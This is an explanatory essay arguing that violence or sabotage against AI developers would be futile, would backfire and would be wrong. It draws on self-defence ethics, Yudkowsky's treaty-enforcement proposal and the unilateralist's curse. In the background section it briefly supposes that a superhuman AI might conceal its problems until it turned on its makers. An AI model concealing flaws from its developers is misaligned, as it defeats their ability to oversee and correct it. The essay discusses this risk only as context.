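# Would violence against AI developers backfire? The strategic and ethical arguments

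## What is claimed, and who claims it

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and almost all of them reject violence against the people who build it. They argue that attacks would not stop the technology, would damage the effort to make AI safe, and would be wrong whatever they achieved. Critics find this combination of views hard to believe. The argument stopped being hypothetical in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

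In this report, *violence* means unlawful force or threats by private persons against people or property. *Sabotage* is deliberate damage to equipment, software or facilities, meant to stop or slow work. *Lawful force* is force that states use under known rules, for example to enforce a ban or a treaty. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

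### The belief and the people who hold it

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would far outdo the best human minds in practically every field. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarize the worry in *AI Safety*: a system with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity. Yudkowsky (2026) gives a longer version in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Engineers make a modern AI by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and nobody has decided everything those numbers will then do. Methods that control a weaker system may fail on a much stronger one. Engineers in most fields can learn from such failures and try again, but a superhuman system might conceal the problem until it turned on its makers, and they might not get a second attempt.

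Many informed people are unconvinced. A review in Lawfare of the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares judges its central thesis unproven, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the theory is framed so that evidence of how today's systems behave cannot count against it. But some insiders share the belief. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making an AI's goals match what people want) at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

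The *AI safety movement* is a loose grouping of everyone who works to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It includes Hubinger, protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's nonprofit, which wants an international ban on superintelligence. Some members work for companies that other members want to close.

### The challenge

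Some critics say that anyone who really believed this would be attacking AI companies. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published just after the attack on Altman's home, makes the argument in full. It argues that larger harms justify more extreme responses, so a consistent utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their total consequences, would at some point have to regard petitions as an abdication of responsibility. The Dossier quotes PauseAI's statement that violence is "antithetical to everything we stand for" and accepts that such statements come across as sincere, but objects that they don't refute the logic.

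*Taking political violence seriously*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, breaks that logic into steps. They come from a conversation with a friend who doubts that superintelligence is possible:

1. Superintelligence will arrive.
2. It will almost certainly be terrible for humanity.
3. If something will be terrible for humanity, people should do everything they can to stop it.
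4. Violence stops things, because it makes the public take a problem seriously and frightens the people doing the work.
5. So anyone who accepts the first two steps should turn to violence.

As the post tells it, the friend found it unthinkable that violence could be justified, so he concluded that superintelligence must be impossible. He was not trying to recruit anyone to violence. Yudkowsky rightly mocks this inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, since whether a belief might tempt someone into violence has no bearing on whether it is true. Other critics accept that the belief would justify violence, but argue that its believers can't be serious because none of them is bombing anything.

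The challenge often comes with a milder complaint, that apocalyptic talk about AI helps cause violence. Spider's Web's *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, responded to the attack by saying that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas have consequences. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that believing an apocalypse is looming makes people more tolerant of extreme acts, and adds that much of the apocalyptic talk has come from industry leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk. A person can accept this claim about what causes violence and still think that nothing in the belief justifies it.

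The blogger nablatheta, in *Terrorism is bad actually*, says that the challenge always comes from someone who already dislikes AI safety people, and is made in good faith "approximately 0% of the time". Yudkowsky also attributes it mainly to opponents, and describes some enthusiasts for faster AI development taunting worried people for not resorting to force. Both writers are parties to the dispute, and neither has counted cases. The written examples mostly fit their account, since The Dossier is hostile and the friend is a sceptic. An exception appeared under nablatheta's own post, where a long-time LessWrong reader who had once donated to MIRI wondered whether someone who thought cooperation hopeless and the danger imminent might see violence as a way to buy "a month or two of normalcy" for their family. He thought it honourable to refuse, but also thought that refusing required extra steps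 of reasoning beyond the worry about AI.

### Three replies

Opponents of violence tend to give all their reasons together. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in a few lines that violence is immoral, ineffective and damaging to the cause. But these reasons are logically separate and count against different steps of the challenge.

The *futility reply* denies the fourth step, holding that violence would not stop AI. Yudkowsky argues that a ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in one country endangers all the others, and that if any one researcher or company were lost, the rest would carry on. He compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. *Taking political violence seriously* calls this a poor analogy, because an attack on researchers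 has at least some imaginable route to slowing research. That objection seems fair. The post still concludes that violence would not stop AI, arguing that violence on a scale large enough to matter would be harder to coordinate than a worldwide ban and would also need secrecy.

In its careful form, the futility reply is that violence might cause some delay but would not save humanity. Yudkowsky allows that shutting down 5% of AI research would mean that everyone dies "after slightly more time". The donor's question about a month or two concerns this difference between delaying the deaths and preventing them.

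The *backfire reply* is that violence would leave the cause worse off than no violence at all. This does not follow from futility, since an attack could achieve nothing without harming the movement. An attack could also gain some time and still backfire, if the damage it did outweighed the time gained. The backfire reply is needed to show that violence is a bad bet even for a desperate person, because likely failure is a weak argument to people who think they have nothing left to lose.

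The *moral reply* is that violence is wrong, and would be wrong even if it worked. It rejects the third step, the idea that a large enough danger justifies any means. Zvi says outright that violence is wrong, and explains that his allies write more about futility because nearly everyone already agrees on the morality, so effectiveness is what needs arguing. Critics accuse people who say only that violence would fail of being willing to use it if it would succeed. Zvi finds that standard absurd. Some people in the movement are less comfortable with the emphasis on futility and want the moral objection stated first and loudly, even though it may be the reason least likely to dissuade someone contemplating an attack.

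In practice, the replies also depend on one another. nablatheta argues that terrorism fails largely because people think it is wrong and punish it to protect the understanding that disputes are settled with words, not force. If so, the moral norm helps cause the backfire.

### Private violence and the force of states

Much of the confusion about what the movement wants goes back to one magazine article. On 29 March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The same day, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down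 the large clusters of GPUs (the specialised chips that train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training.

In the passage people remember from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting conflict and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

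That passage is about action by states, and nothing in it calls for violence by private individuals. But the short version spread faster. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* summarized the shift in the debate as "data centers should be bombed", and the quotation marks are Techdirt's. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, by the newsletter writer daveshap, attributed to Yudkowsky the words "bomb the data centers, and to hell with any political fallout", which are not in his article. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence correctly but said, in its own words, that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary".

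Yudkowsky has answered several times. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he calls "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation and says that he meant state force to protect a ban already in place, "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb". He writes that he spelled out the threat because a treaty without enforcement is not a real one and because wars have started when one side misread what the other would fight over. He distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid by obeying a known rule from force that can come from anyone. He also denies that he proposed "nuking" anything. His critics have some basis for that charge, because in an off-the-cuff remark before the TIME article he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.

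A more substantial objection, raised by commenters discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, so a strike on a non-signatory goes well beyond "enforcement". Others replied that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and that a state openly building biological weapons could expect a similar response even if it had not signed the convention against them. Yudkowsky conceded that the idea was extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. The 2025 book keeps the proposal. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, quotes the book as proposing that an international coalition act through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes".

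The plan tests the limits of lawful force, and a reader may well think it reckless (one commenter called it "absolutely insane"). But that objection is about what governments should do, and it does not support the claim that Yudkowsky called for private attacks.

### Does damage to property count?

Legal and dictionary definitions differ on whether violence includes damage to property, and activists disagree about it too. Those who would keep the word for attacks on people say that harming a person is plainly worse than damaging property, and that English has no other word for it. They can also point to the label "ecoterrorism", which is based largely on arson and tree-spiking (driving metal into trunks to deter loggers) and made environmentalists in general look more dangerous than they were.

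The case for counting property damage as violence is mostly practical. Many people already use the word that way, and a movement the public sees as violent will not recover its reputation by arguing semantics. Attacks on property can escalate, since the law commonly lets owners use proportionate force to defend what is theirs. Arson can also kill people the arsonist never meant to hurt. Stop AI uses this wider definition. PauseAI hardly needs to choose a definition, because it rules out all illegal activity.

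The wider sense of violence seems the better default, but it should exclude graffiti, which involves almost no force, and lawsuits, harsh criticism and lobbying, which are not violence on any useful definition. The wider sense also makes research harder to interpret. A study that groups broken windows with shootings may reveal little about either, so it matters which of the two a given finding concerns.

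### The fullest list of ways it could backfire

The longest list of arguments is in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post written to rebut the idea that someone who believes in AI doom and cares only about consequences might rationally endorse violence. It lists seventeen mechanisms and a closing point. They fall into four groups.

| Where the effect falls | What the post predicts |
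|---|---|
| On the work itself | States and companies would win any contest of force. People and money would move somewhere safer. Commercial and military motives would keep development going. |
| On the movement's standing | Stigma would spread to everyone who argues for safety. Crime stories would crowd out the arguments. Officials would cancel meetings. Surveillance would grow, and banks and web hosts would drop safety groups. Opponents could stage attacks and blame the movement. Harm to bystanders would end public sympathy. |
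| On governments and the race | China would break off contact, and with it would go the hope of a global agreement. AI would become a security threat that justifies emergency measures outside normal politics (securitization). Frightened leaders would speed up. Crisis would promote people at ease with secrecy and confrontation. |
| Inside companies and the research field | Developers would classify research, cancel audits and silence whistleblowers. Staff would close ranks around the victims. Safety advocates would lose access to decision-makers. Cautious researchers would avoid the field. |

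The closing point, addressed to people who think all is lost, is that even a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would be an enormous loss, and that some outcomes might be worse than extinction.

The top row of the table is the futility reply, and the other three are the backfire reply. The moral reply does not appear. The post supports each mechanism with a short paragraph of reasoning, hedged with "likely" and "probably", and gives no data. The post's author chose not to set out the best case for violence, for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That is understandable, but it means the post doesn't test its list against the opposing case, and one reader remarked that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to correct it in the comments.

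### What kind of evidence could settle it

Most of these predictions can be tested in some way, though not all in the same way. The prediction that violence would be futile depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which others take over the work when a person, company or facility drops out. Resignations, business failures and supply shortages all provide evidence about this, and none of them involves violence.

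Evidence on how violence affects a movement's standing comes from records of past campaigns and from experiments in which researchers show people accounts of violent or peaceful protest, then measure support for the cause. Both kinds of evidence can count against the claim that violence backfires. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing the *radical flank effect*, and it can be positive. The historical records also have a labelling problem. A commenter on nablatheta's post observed that violent groups that win tend to be remembered as liberators, so a count of how often "terrorists" fail is biased toward failure.

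Predictions about governments and arms races are harder to check. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence is limited to formal models and analogies with other technologies, which deserve less confidence than a measured result. Effects inside companies should be visible in how they treated staff, auditors and critics after the threats and attacks since 2025, but there have been few such incidents.

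No experiment can show that violence is wrong, and the moral argument against it would still hold if an attack were found to have delayed AI development or won sympathy. Facts are still relevant, because part of that argument concerns how far a person acting alone should trust his own judgement that his case is an exception. A formal result called the *unilateralist's curse* shows that when many well-meaning people can each act alone, the act happens too often, because the person who most overestimates its value is the one who decides.

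## Moral arguments against violence, whatever its effects

The moral argument is that attacking AI developers would be wrong even if it worked. Almost everyone thinks a bystander may kill a murderer to save the victim, so a flat ban on killing is too simple a defence of this view. Someone who believes that AI companies are about to kill everyone may think he is that bystander. Philosophers have worked out in some detail the conditions under which one person may harm another to protect others. An attack on an AI employee does not meet those conditions, though philosophers would disagree about some of them.

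### Rights that good results do not cancel

A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If only results matter, and the killing has no other effects, the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. Most people find that monstrous. Deontology is a family of moral theories that try to account for this reaction. Its most familiar versions hold that some choices are wrong however good their consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains.

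Some deontologists hold that certain choices are wrong even when making them would mean fewer wrongs of the same kind. On this view, a person may not murder one innocent person to stop somebody else murdering two. Each person must obey the rule against murder, and nobody has a duty to reduce the total number of murders by committing some. The argument for attacking AI developers is that it would prevent far more deaths than it caused, but on this view that would not justify murdering them.

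Deontologists disagree about the basis of the prohibition. Some base it on a person's duty to keep his own conduct free of evil, which critics find self-absorbed when other people's lives are at stake. Others base it on the victim's right not to be killed, which other people's needs do not cancel. That right also helps explain what is wrong with injuring one person to frighten researchers into quitting. Such an attack harms the victim as a means, which many deontologists think is harder to justify than harming someone as a side effect.

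But unlike the healthy patient, who has nothing to do with the organ failure, an AI engineer is helping to create the danger, if the fears are right. So the best case for violence is that the engineer has lost her rights, not that they are outweighed.

### Killing in defence of others

Only strict pacifists deny that a victim may kill someone who is culpably trying to murder him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two ways to justify harming a person who has not consented to it. The lesser-evil justification covers a bystander who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. That one person keeps his right not to be killed, so the good achieved must be much greater than the harm, and many people think somebody would owe compensation for it. The liability justification covers killing the attempted murderer, who has no right against defensive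 force in the circumstances, so he has no grounds to complain and may not fight back. A third party may usually act on the victim's behalf, because the attacker's loss of his right doesn't depend on who is defending.

The philosopher Quong adds that harming someone can be wrong, all things considered, even if that person is liable to harm. He also distinguishes defensive harm from punishment, so what the person deserves is irrelevant. Anger at what an AI company has already done therefore gives no defensive reason to attack anyone who works there.

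### Has an AI employee lost her rights?

Philosophers disagree about liability more than about anything else in this area, and they test their theories on hard cases. In one, a careful driver loses control of her well-maintained car and will kill a man unless he blows it up. In another, the wind blows someone down a well, where she will crush the person trapped at the bottom. The main theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defense differ on whether these people are liable, and would also differ on an engineer at a frontier developer. The last column below is for the engineer, on the assumption that her work will contribute to a catastrophe and that she reasonably believes it won't.

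| Theory | Who is liable for an unjust threat | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Kimberly Ferzan) | Only someone who is to blame for it | Not liable |
| Causal (Judith Jarvis Thomson) | Anyone who will otherwise violate the victim's rights, even without acting | Perhaps liable, though the theory's standard cases are direct threats |
| Responsibility (Jeff McMahan, Michael Otsuka) | Anyone morally responsible for it, including someone who knowingly took a risk | Perhaps liable, if she knew the work was risky |
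| Moral status (Quong) | Someone who treats the victim as lacking a right that the victim has | Depends on whether AI development is a justified practice, as careful driving is |

*Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for someone who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being culpable. One of its examples is a person who justifiably but mistakenly thinks that a risky activity will not wrongfully harm anyone, which describes this engineer well.

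The responsibility theory probably makes the strongest case that an AI engineer is liable. McMahan thinks the careful driver is liable because she chose an activity she knew to be risky, and if it goes wrong, it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to bear it. An engineer who has heard respected colleagues warn of extinction knows more about the risk she is taking than most drivers do about theirs. Seth Lazar objects that a foreseeable risk plus terrible luck is not enough to make someone lose the right to life. The objection is stronger for people who join AI companies to make the technology safer. They have good reason to think morality requires them to be there, and it seems unfair for them to forfeit their lives by acting on it.

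She is also far removed from the harm, because other people will train, sell and run the system she works on, and in the feared scenario the system itself does the killing. Some philosophers think only people who directly threaten others are liable to be killed. Their critics imagine a team in which one person makes arrows, another poisons them and a third shoots, and point out that the first two seem as liable as the archer. The usual answer is that those three are working together to kill someone. Whatever the risks of their product, people at an AI company are not working together to kill anyone.

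Several writers hold that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed. A thought experiment about a bathtub challenges this view. A man wants to drown his victim and offers $20 to anyone who helps. He gets 110 helpers, who each pour in a litre of water, though 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes any difference, yet the victim may surely kill one of them if he can't escape otherwise. This is about as close as the literature comes to the case of a large company. But killing a helper is defensible only because it is stipulated that this lets the victim escape, since stopping one helper would still leave 109 litres, enough to drown him. The helpers presumably also know that they are drowning somebody.

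In all these cases the threat is real, whereas an actual attacker only believes that it is. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, notes that self-defence always comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, yet the large literature on it almost never addresses how probable that harm must be. This is a serious gap for AI, since informed people put the danger anywhere from negligible to nearly certain. The case of a mistaken attacker is clearer. In one of McMahan's examples, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison and takes aim at the murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down outside. Her mistake is reasonable, but the twin has done nothing to lose his rights, and on the responsibility theory she becomes liable to defensive force. So the theory that most readily makes AI engineers liable to attack makes anyone who attacks them in error at least as liable.

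### Defending people who have not asked for it

A further objection to an attacker who says he is defending humanity is that hardly anyone has asked him to. Several philosophers think a defender may not act for people who validly refuse his help. In Parry's version, a defender weighing whether to act must not count any good he would do for those who refuse. Suppose a man is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people in it, and the only way to stop him would also kill a bystander. If stopping him is permissible to save five people but not four, the defender may not act if even one of the five validly refuses.

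People's refusal to be defended by violence probably can't decide the AI case by itself, because others, possibly a great many, would not refuse. Still, an attack is harder to justify because people who share the attacker's fear are among those urging him to stop.

### Necessity

A defender may not kill an attacker he could stop by breaking an arm. Philosophers usually take necessity to mean choosing the available option that does the least harm, with harm to people who are liable to it counting somewhat less. The chances of success also matter. If killing the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance, killing may still be necessary, but perhaps not if breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance.

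People who want to stop AI can lobby, sue, protest and campaign for a treaty. Even if a desperate person is right that none of this will work, he hasn't shown that violence is necessary, because an act can't be necessary for an end it doesn't achieve. He would have to show that violence has a better chance than the peaceful options, by a wide enough margin to justify hurting someone. Whether it does depends on how easily the industry can replace what it loses.

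Some recent work would make the condition stricter. Oberman and Frowe argue that other ways of doing as much good are relevant, whereas the usual assumption is that a defender compares only ways of saving particular people from a particular threat. Suppose a bystander has time either to save five people by diverting a trolley onto a workman or to save five different people by diverting a second trolley onto an empty track. It seems plainly wrong to choose the option that kills the workman. If Oberman and Frowe are right, a would-be attacker has to compare the attack with everything else he could do to save as many lives.

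Not everyone accepts that unnecessary force wrongs its target. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary defence, while culpable ones also forfeit certain rights against unnecessary defence. This doesn't much help someone who attacks an AI engineer, because the attacker would first have to show that the engineer is culpable.

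### Proportionality

Proportionality compares the harm an act does with the good it achieves, so killing someone to avoid a slap is disproportionate. This looks like the easiest condition for a defender of violence to meet, because one death hardly seems disproportionate when the alternative is the death of everyone. But if an attack leaves the chance of extinction unchanged, it has achieved nothing, and the size of the catastrophe does not count in its favour.

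McMahan distinguishes *narrow* proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable to some harm, from *wide* proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are not. The wide test is much stricter. If a grenade thrown at an attacker would also hit a bystander, the good it does must be considerably greater than the harm to the bystander. An attack on a home or an office must pass the wide test because it endangers relatives, neighbours, cleaners and guards. Any harm to an engineer who turns out not to be liable must pass it too.

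McMahan thinks that a sincere mistake also reduces the harm to which a person is liable. Quong disagrees, and gives the example of a man who starts a fight after his friends secretly got him drunk. Quong sees no reason why the person he attacks should have to use less force than against a sober attacker.

Large numbers make the problem worse. When a gang attacks one innocent person, it seems proportionate to kill several of the attackers, and weighing each attacker separately against the victim sets no limit on how many may be killed. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, especially when the attackers are not fully to blame, and have proposed various limits without agreeing on one. If an argument justifies killing one AI engineer as a liable threat, it is hard to see why it would not also justify killing thousands, and that seems to me a reason to distrust it.

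Damage to property is easier to justify on all these tests, since a right to property matters less than a right to life. A deontologist can consistently regard sabotage as a lesser wrong than assault. The saboteur still has to show that the damage is necessary and does some good, and sabotage is no longer easier to justify if it puts anyone in danger.

### A chance of success

Someone might admit that an attack would achieve nothing and still want to resist. Philosophers discuss futile resistance using the example of Wayne, who is surrounded by gunmen and could shoot one or two of them before the rest killed him, but has no realistic hope of surviving. Under a strict necessity condition, Wayne would have to submit, and Statman thinks this counts heavily against any theory that implies it. He suggests that Wayne can still defend his honour even though he can't save his life. Flanigan sees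 futile resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong.

The former MIRI donor who commented on nablatheta's post made a similar point about AI. He said many people see "going down in a futile blaze of glory" as a classic way to keep their dignity, but he saw more honour in refusing to do so.

Wayne, however, is shooting at people who know they are about to murder him, while a self-appointed defender of humanity would be shooting at people who think they are doing ordinary or even valuable work. A closer comparison is a victim who has swallowed a fatal dose of poison with no antidote and could still kill the poisoner, although the poisoner, unlike the engineer, is a deliberate murderer. On some theories the poisoner is not liable to be killed, because killing her would not avert the threat; on others she is liable because of what she has done. Quong holds that even culpable people keep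 a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could easily avoid inflicting.

The attacker could also aim only to give everyone a few more months, which would be a real good and wouldn't require stopping AI. But he would need grounds for thinking that his attack would achieve this, and he would still have to meet the other conditions.

### Do the stakes override the rule?

Someone could grant that the engineer has not lost her rights but argue that the stakes are high enough to override them. This is the lesser-evil justification on an enormous scale, and many deontologists accept some version of it. *Threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, is the view that people may violate rights only when the consequences of respecting them would be bad enough. Tyler Cook, who argues that it is a genuine form of deontology, names Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis among its critics.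 A common complaint is that any threshold looks arbitrary, because it is hard to explain why a thousand deaths would be enough to justify violating rights if 999 would not.

Nobody needs to settle that to see that human extinction would be over the line. It doesn't follow that an attack would be justified. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if nobody attacks, *q* the chance if somebody does, and *N* the number of people who would die. What the attacker can offer in return for violating someone's rights is

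$$(p - q) \times N$$

expected lives saved. He can't claim the full *p* × *N*, which measures how bad the situation is. If the attack makes no difference, *p* equals *q* and he has saved nobody, however large *N* is. If it makes extinction more likely, the result is negative.

An obvious objection is that even a very small chance of success may be enough. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is more than many thresholds would require.

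I don't find this convincing, because nobody can estimate the effect of an attack to within one part in a million, and it is as easy to imagine an attack raising the risk by that much as lowering it. It is also unclear whether a threshold deontologist should count tiny chances this way, since the standard examples concern disasters that the act would definitely prevent. If a slim chance of averting extinction were enough to override rights, they would protect nobody from a person who held a sufficiently frightening theory.

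### Minds that make exceptions for themselves

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that the attacker is a poor judge of his own case, contrary to the assumption made so far. Revolutionaries often start out sincerely believing that they are better than the corrupt people in power and end up corrupted themselves. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors did well by seizing power while believing that they were acting for the good of the tribe, and people today have inherited both the behaviour and the belief. The feeling that it is righteous to seize power is therefore poor evidence that doing so would help anyone else.

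He calls this running on "corrupted hardware", and his remedy is a rule that sounds contradictory: a tribe does best if its members refuse to murder even when a murder would benefit the tribe. He considered a milder wording, which would forbid murder when it only *seems* to benefit the tribe, but people would answer that in their case it really would.

A philosopher might reply with a case in which killing one person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky answers that a human being can never have that certainty. He then admits that this feels like a dodge, since people do face such choices, and every legal system in effect accepts that some innocent people will go to jail. He doesn't think the rule against murder is ultimately right in itself, and says a mind without the human bias might properly kill one to save five. He describes his position as consequentialism applied one level up, in which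 a person considers what happens when people like him reason that the end justifies the means. A reader pointed out that the philosopher R. M. Hare had already drawn much the same contrast between human beings and "angels".

The essay's evidence is thin. It offers an evolutionary story and mentions historical statistics without giving any. The story is about acts that benefit the person doing them, so it fits a lone attacker less well, because he can expect prison or death. Anger or the wish to matter may distort his judgement just as badly, but that is a different explanation. The story fits rather well with a founder who decides that the world will be safer if he is the one to build superintelligence.

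Another objection is that a bias justifies some distrust of one's own judgement, but it is unclear how much. If the stakes are large enough, even a heavily discounted judgement might favour the act. That may be true, but the bias also does the most damage when the stakes are large, because anyone who thinks he is saving the world can regard every scruple as trivial by comparison. The problem gets worse when many people each have the chance to act on a mistake.

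Rule consequentialism leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone's brain is corrupt. It holds that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. nablatheta argues that everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one, and some of them are right, but if they all turned to violence, the arrangement that lets people settle disputes with words would collapse and everyone would be worse off. Under that arrangement, a physically weak person can sue a huge company and win.

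A rule permitting violence by anyone who sincerely believes that millions of lives depend on it would permit attacks by both sides of the AI debate. Zvi reports that some AI enthusiasts argue that because AI could cure diseases, anyone who delays it is a murderer, and that some of them have called for violence on those grounds. He also quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, saying that an investor had called for violence against him.

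The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it is irrational to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The problem with adding an exception for real emergencies is that people would judge for themselves whether it applied, so in practice it would cover everyone who believed they were in one.

### Why a state may do what a private person may not

Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a ban on superintelligence, by force if necessary, so he has to explain why state force is better than private violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he answers that people can predict and avoid lawful force, whereas private violence can come from anyone. Where the law works as it should, people know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. The force comes from a short list of sources (country, state, county, city) whose rules an ordinary person can learn. He accepts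 that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, and that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of his harvest. Even so, he thinks it makes a real difference to people if they can stay safe by obeying. He wants the law to be the only thing Altman has to fear if he builds a superintelligence.

A commenter on LessWrong agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. The commenter thought that Parliament was justified in taking up arms against Charles I because it kept to the norms the king was breaking, and that its official standing mattered little. States can also be capricious. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and some governments routinely make exceptions to their own laws.

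The objection is right that predictability and statehood do not always go together. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he describes how force works in a "high-functioning ideal state" and says that not all actual countries qualify. But this does not help the case for a lone attacker, who has no public rules or institution behind him and whom nobody can hold to any commitment. The argument also counts against capricious governments.

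Another gap worries me more, which is that predictable violence would plainly be wrong too. A private group could announce a clear rule, such as that anyone who leaves the industry will come to no harm, and its targets could then predict and avoid the violence. Unpredictability therefore can't be the only objection. Part of the remaining problem is that if one group may issue ultimatums, so may every other group with a grievance, and nobody could obey them all. The group would also be acting as lawmaker, judge and police, with no court in which its targets could contest the charge.

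Another commenter asked what people should do when the law refuses to act because the companies have bought influence over it. It is fair to worry that lawful methods may not succeed, and this matters to whether violence is necessary, but it doesn't make a private attack a form of law enforcement.

### Is the restraint only strategic?

Critics often say that the movement rejects violence only because it wouldn't work. In one post that Zvi collects, a user called phrygian tells Yudkowsky that his only logical reasons against smaller acts of violence are about whether they work, and that his views therefore "justify violence of any kind".

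Zvi says effectiveness is the part that needs arguing, and he also complains that the demands for condemnation keep growing. People who call violence immoral are then faulted for not promising to condemn it even if it worked. Zvi compares this to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry at having had to ask. He makes the promise anyway, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

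Yudkowsky's own explanation is about persuasion. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he considers replying that people who fear extinction may simply be good people with morals. He thinks some readers would agree but others would be unconvinced, whereas the point that violence wouldn't work answers everyone. *Taking political violence seriously* sets morality aside for a similar reason. A footnote says that violence is immoral, but the post is addressed to someone who thinks the stakes outweigh that.

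The critics are right that someone who judges each act only by its expected results could abandon his restraint if the facts changed. Yudkowsky is a consequentialist of a sort, so the charge is closer to being true of him than of a deontologist. But the rule in his 2008 essay is meant for people whose calculations favour murder. Under it, they should distrust those calculations, and the rule would be useless if they dropped it at that point. According to one LessWrong commenter, when someone on Twitter asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, Yudkowsky answered that he had said no such thing and linked to that essay.

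Most people probably refrain from violence for a simpler reason, which is that they dislike it. In a post, nablatheta mentions "the obvious deontological reason" in passing before turning to the practical ones. A reader commented that the deontological reason is the only real one, and that AI safety people don't bomb data centres "because they don't like violence".

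## The unilateralist's curse as a model of lone sabotage

Yudkowsky's warning about people who make exceptions for themselves depends on the person deciding being biased. The unilateralist's curse gives a reason for restraint even if everyone is unbiased and unselfish. When many people can each take an action alone, it gets taken more often than it should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the argument formally. The paper doesn't discuss political violence, so applying it to a saboteur extends the argument, and some of its assumptions fit that case badly.

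One hypothetical example in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others can no longer keep it secret. A real case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits later ruined large areas of farmland.

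### The model

Suppose *N* people could each carry out the same act. Its true value, *V*\*, is its effect on the common good, which is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows *V*\*, so each person estimates it. Each estimate equals *V*\* plus a random error *d*, which is independent of everyone else's error and as likely to be too low as too high. Anyone whose estimate is above zero acts, and the act happens if at least one person does so.

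If the act is harmful, *V*\* is negative, and a person goes ahead by mistake when the error is bigger than −*V*\*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no bigger than *x*. The chance that any one person makes the mistake is then

$$p = 1 - F(-V^*)$$

Each person correctly holds back with probability 1 − *p*. Because the errors are independent, all *N* hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person does the harmful act is

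$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

As *N* grows, *P* approaches 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the one exception in a footnote. If errors have a maximum size and the act's net harm exceeds that maximum, nobody misjudges the act badly enough to go ahead.

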